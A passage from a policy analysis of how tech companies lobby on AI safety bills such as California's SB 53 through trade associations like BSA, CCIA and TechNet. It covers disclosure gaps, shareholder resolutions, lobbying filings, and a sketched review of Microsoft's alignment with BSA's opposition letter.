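BSA is missing from Microsoft's 2024 list, although BSA named Microsoft as a member in April 2024, within the same fiscal year. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY14* puts BSA among the associations that received more than $1 million, and its *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY18* puts BSA between $100,000 and $499,999. Those lists covered the whole legal and corporate affairs department, while the 2024 list's heading mentions only "US Government Affairs". Another part of Microsoft may now pay BSA, or the payment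 may have fallen below $25,000. Either way, a reader who relied on the 2024 list would wrongly conclude that Microsoft wasn't a member.

The lists also appear late. The newest one on Microsoft's *Public policy engagement* page is for fiscal 2024, which ended more than a year before the votes on SB 53.

### Pressure from shareholders

Shareholders can propose a resolution asking a company to publish a review or disclose its payments. The votes are usually advisory, but companies often prefer to negotiate. Investors filed more than 20 climate lobbying resolutions in the US and Canada for 2022 meetings, but only four went to a vote, because most companies promised progress first. In 2023, 11 went to a vote and won 34% support on average, according to figures a corporate adviser gave Hiar and Cama.

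Investors have a financial reason to ask firms about their lobbying. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2026) estimates that US-listed firms spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it. Firms that spend more opposing climate policy have higher expected returns, which suggests that investors want compensation for the added risk. The same may not hold for AI lobbying.

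Shareholders have asked Amazon for the payment figures missing from its list of groups. In a proposal published by ICCR, they complained that the company had named 656 groups for 2023 without disclosing what it paid them. *Payments for lobbying at AMAZON.COM, INC*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI, records a request for the amount and recipient of every indirect lobbying payment. The undated entry is marked "omitted", so the proposal apparently never reached a vote.

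If Amazon granted such a request, shareholders would learn what it paid CCIA but not whether it agreed with CCIA about SB 53. A resolution asking for a review would be more useful.

### Questions from legislators and better filings

Legislators can ask a company about an association's letter while a bill is pending, when the answer matters most. The wording of the question matters. When Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon about the tax treatment of research spending, Huseman, its vice president for public policy, referred her to the company's published list of groups. A question such as "Do you agree with TechNet that this bill should not protect contractors?" is harder to answer with a link. A company can still decline to reply, and a committee may not want to take the time to question one association's members. But committee staff could at least ask each association which members approved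 its letter.

Legislatures can also require fuller lobbying reports. California's reports omit the filer's position on each bill and its spending on each bill. Wisconsin asks for more detail. The Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *Amazon.com Services LLC* page lists the date Amazon gave notice of its interest in a bill and whether its lobbyists had contacted anyone about it yet. It also records $60,670.19 in spending for 2025 and five hours of communicating with officials.

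Compulsory filings have a big advantage over reviews and public statements because they also cover companies that would rather say nothing. Stating a position on a bill would take a filer almost no time. Spending per bill is harder to report accurately, since many lobbyists work on retainer. Companies could also leave more of their lobbying to associations, so the rule would have to cover associations and their largest funders too.

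### A sketch of a review: Microsoft, BSA and SB 53

Microsoft already has most of what it needs to review its AI lobbying. Under its rules, last amended in August 2025, it checks every year whether its associations fit its policy agenda, and a board committee oversees its policy work. It could apply the method of its climate review to BSA's letter of 21 August 2025 opposing SB 53.

Staff would first record what Microsoft paid BSA, how much of that BSA spent on lobbying, and whether any Microsoft employee had a role in BSA's decision. They would then compare the letter with Microsoft's published commitments, using the July text of the bill that BSA wrote about.

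| Subject | Microsoft's public commitment | BSA's letter | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Publishes one | Publication could give bad actors a "roadmap" | Conflict |
| Yearly outside audits | Lets outsiders test models, but checks its own compliance | Opposed; preferred internal assessments | No conflict |
| Reporting incidents | Will tell regulators "as appropriate" | Wanted fewer reports and a more flexible deadline | No clear conflict |
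| Regulating frontier models at all | Signed the EU's code, but took no public position on SB 53 | Wanted a law on high-risk uses instead | Unknown until Microsoft states its view |

The last row may be the most important. BSA also signed the letter against the RAISE Act, and in 2024 it had asked California to regulate high-risk uses instead of passing SB 1047. By Hodgson and Rembert's test, this record looks more like a settled objection to frontier model laws than a series of complaints about drafting. If asked, Microsoft would have to say whether it shares that objection.

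The conflict over publication would justify a letter asking BSA to drop the "roadmap" argument, but probably not public dissent, because the July text required more detail than Microsoft publishes. That reason no longer applied after the September amendments, so Microsoft should have dissented publicly if BSA had confirmed that it still opposed publication under the new wording.

Resigning from the association would be hard to justify on this evidence. Microsoft's rules bar it from supporting groups that spend "an abundance of their resources" working against its interests and policy agenda, and one letter is far less than that.

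An annual review would also have come too late to affect SB 53. Legislators took the last vote eight days after publishing the final text, which would have left Microsoft little time to get an answer from BSA and write to them. To be useful to legislators, a review policy would have to require staff to check an association's position whenever a bill changes and authorise them to dissent before the vote.
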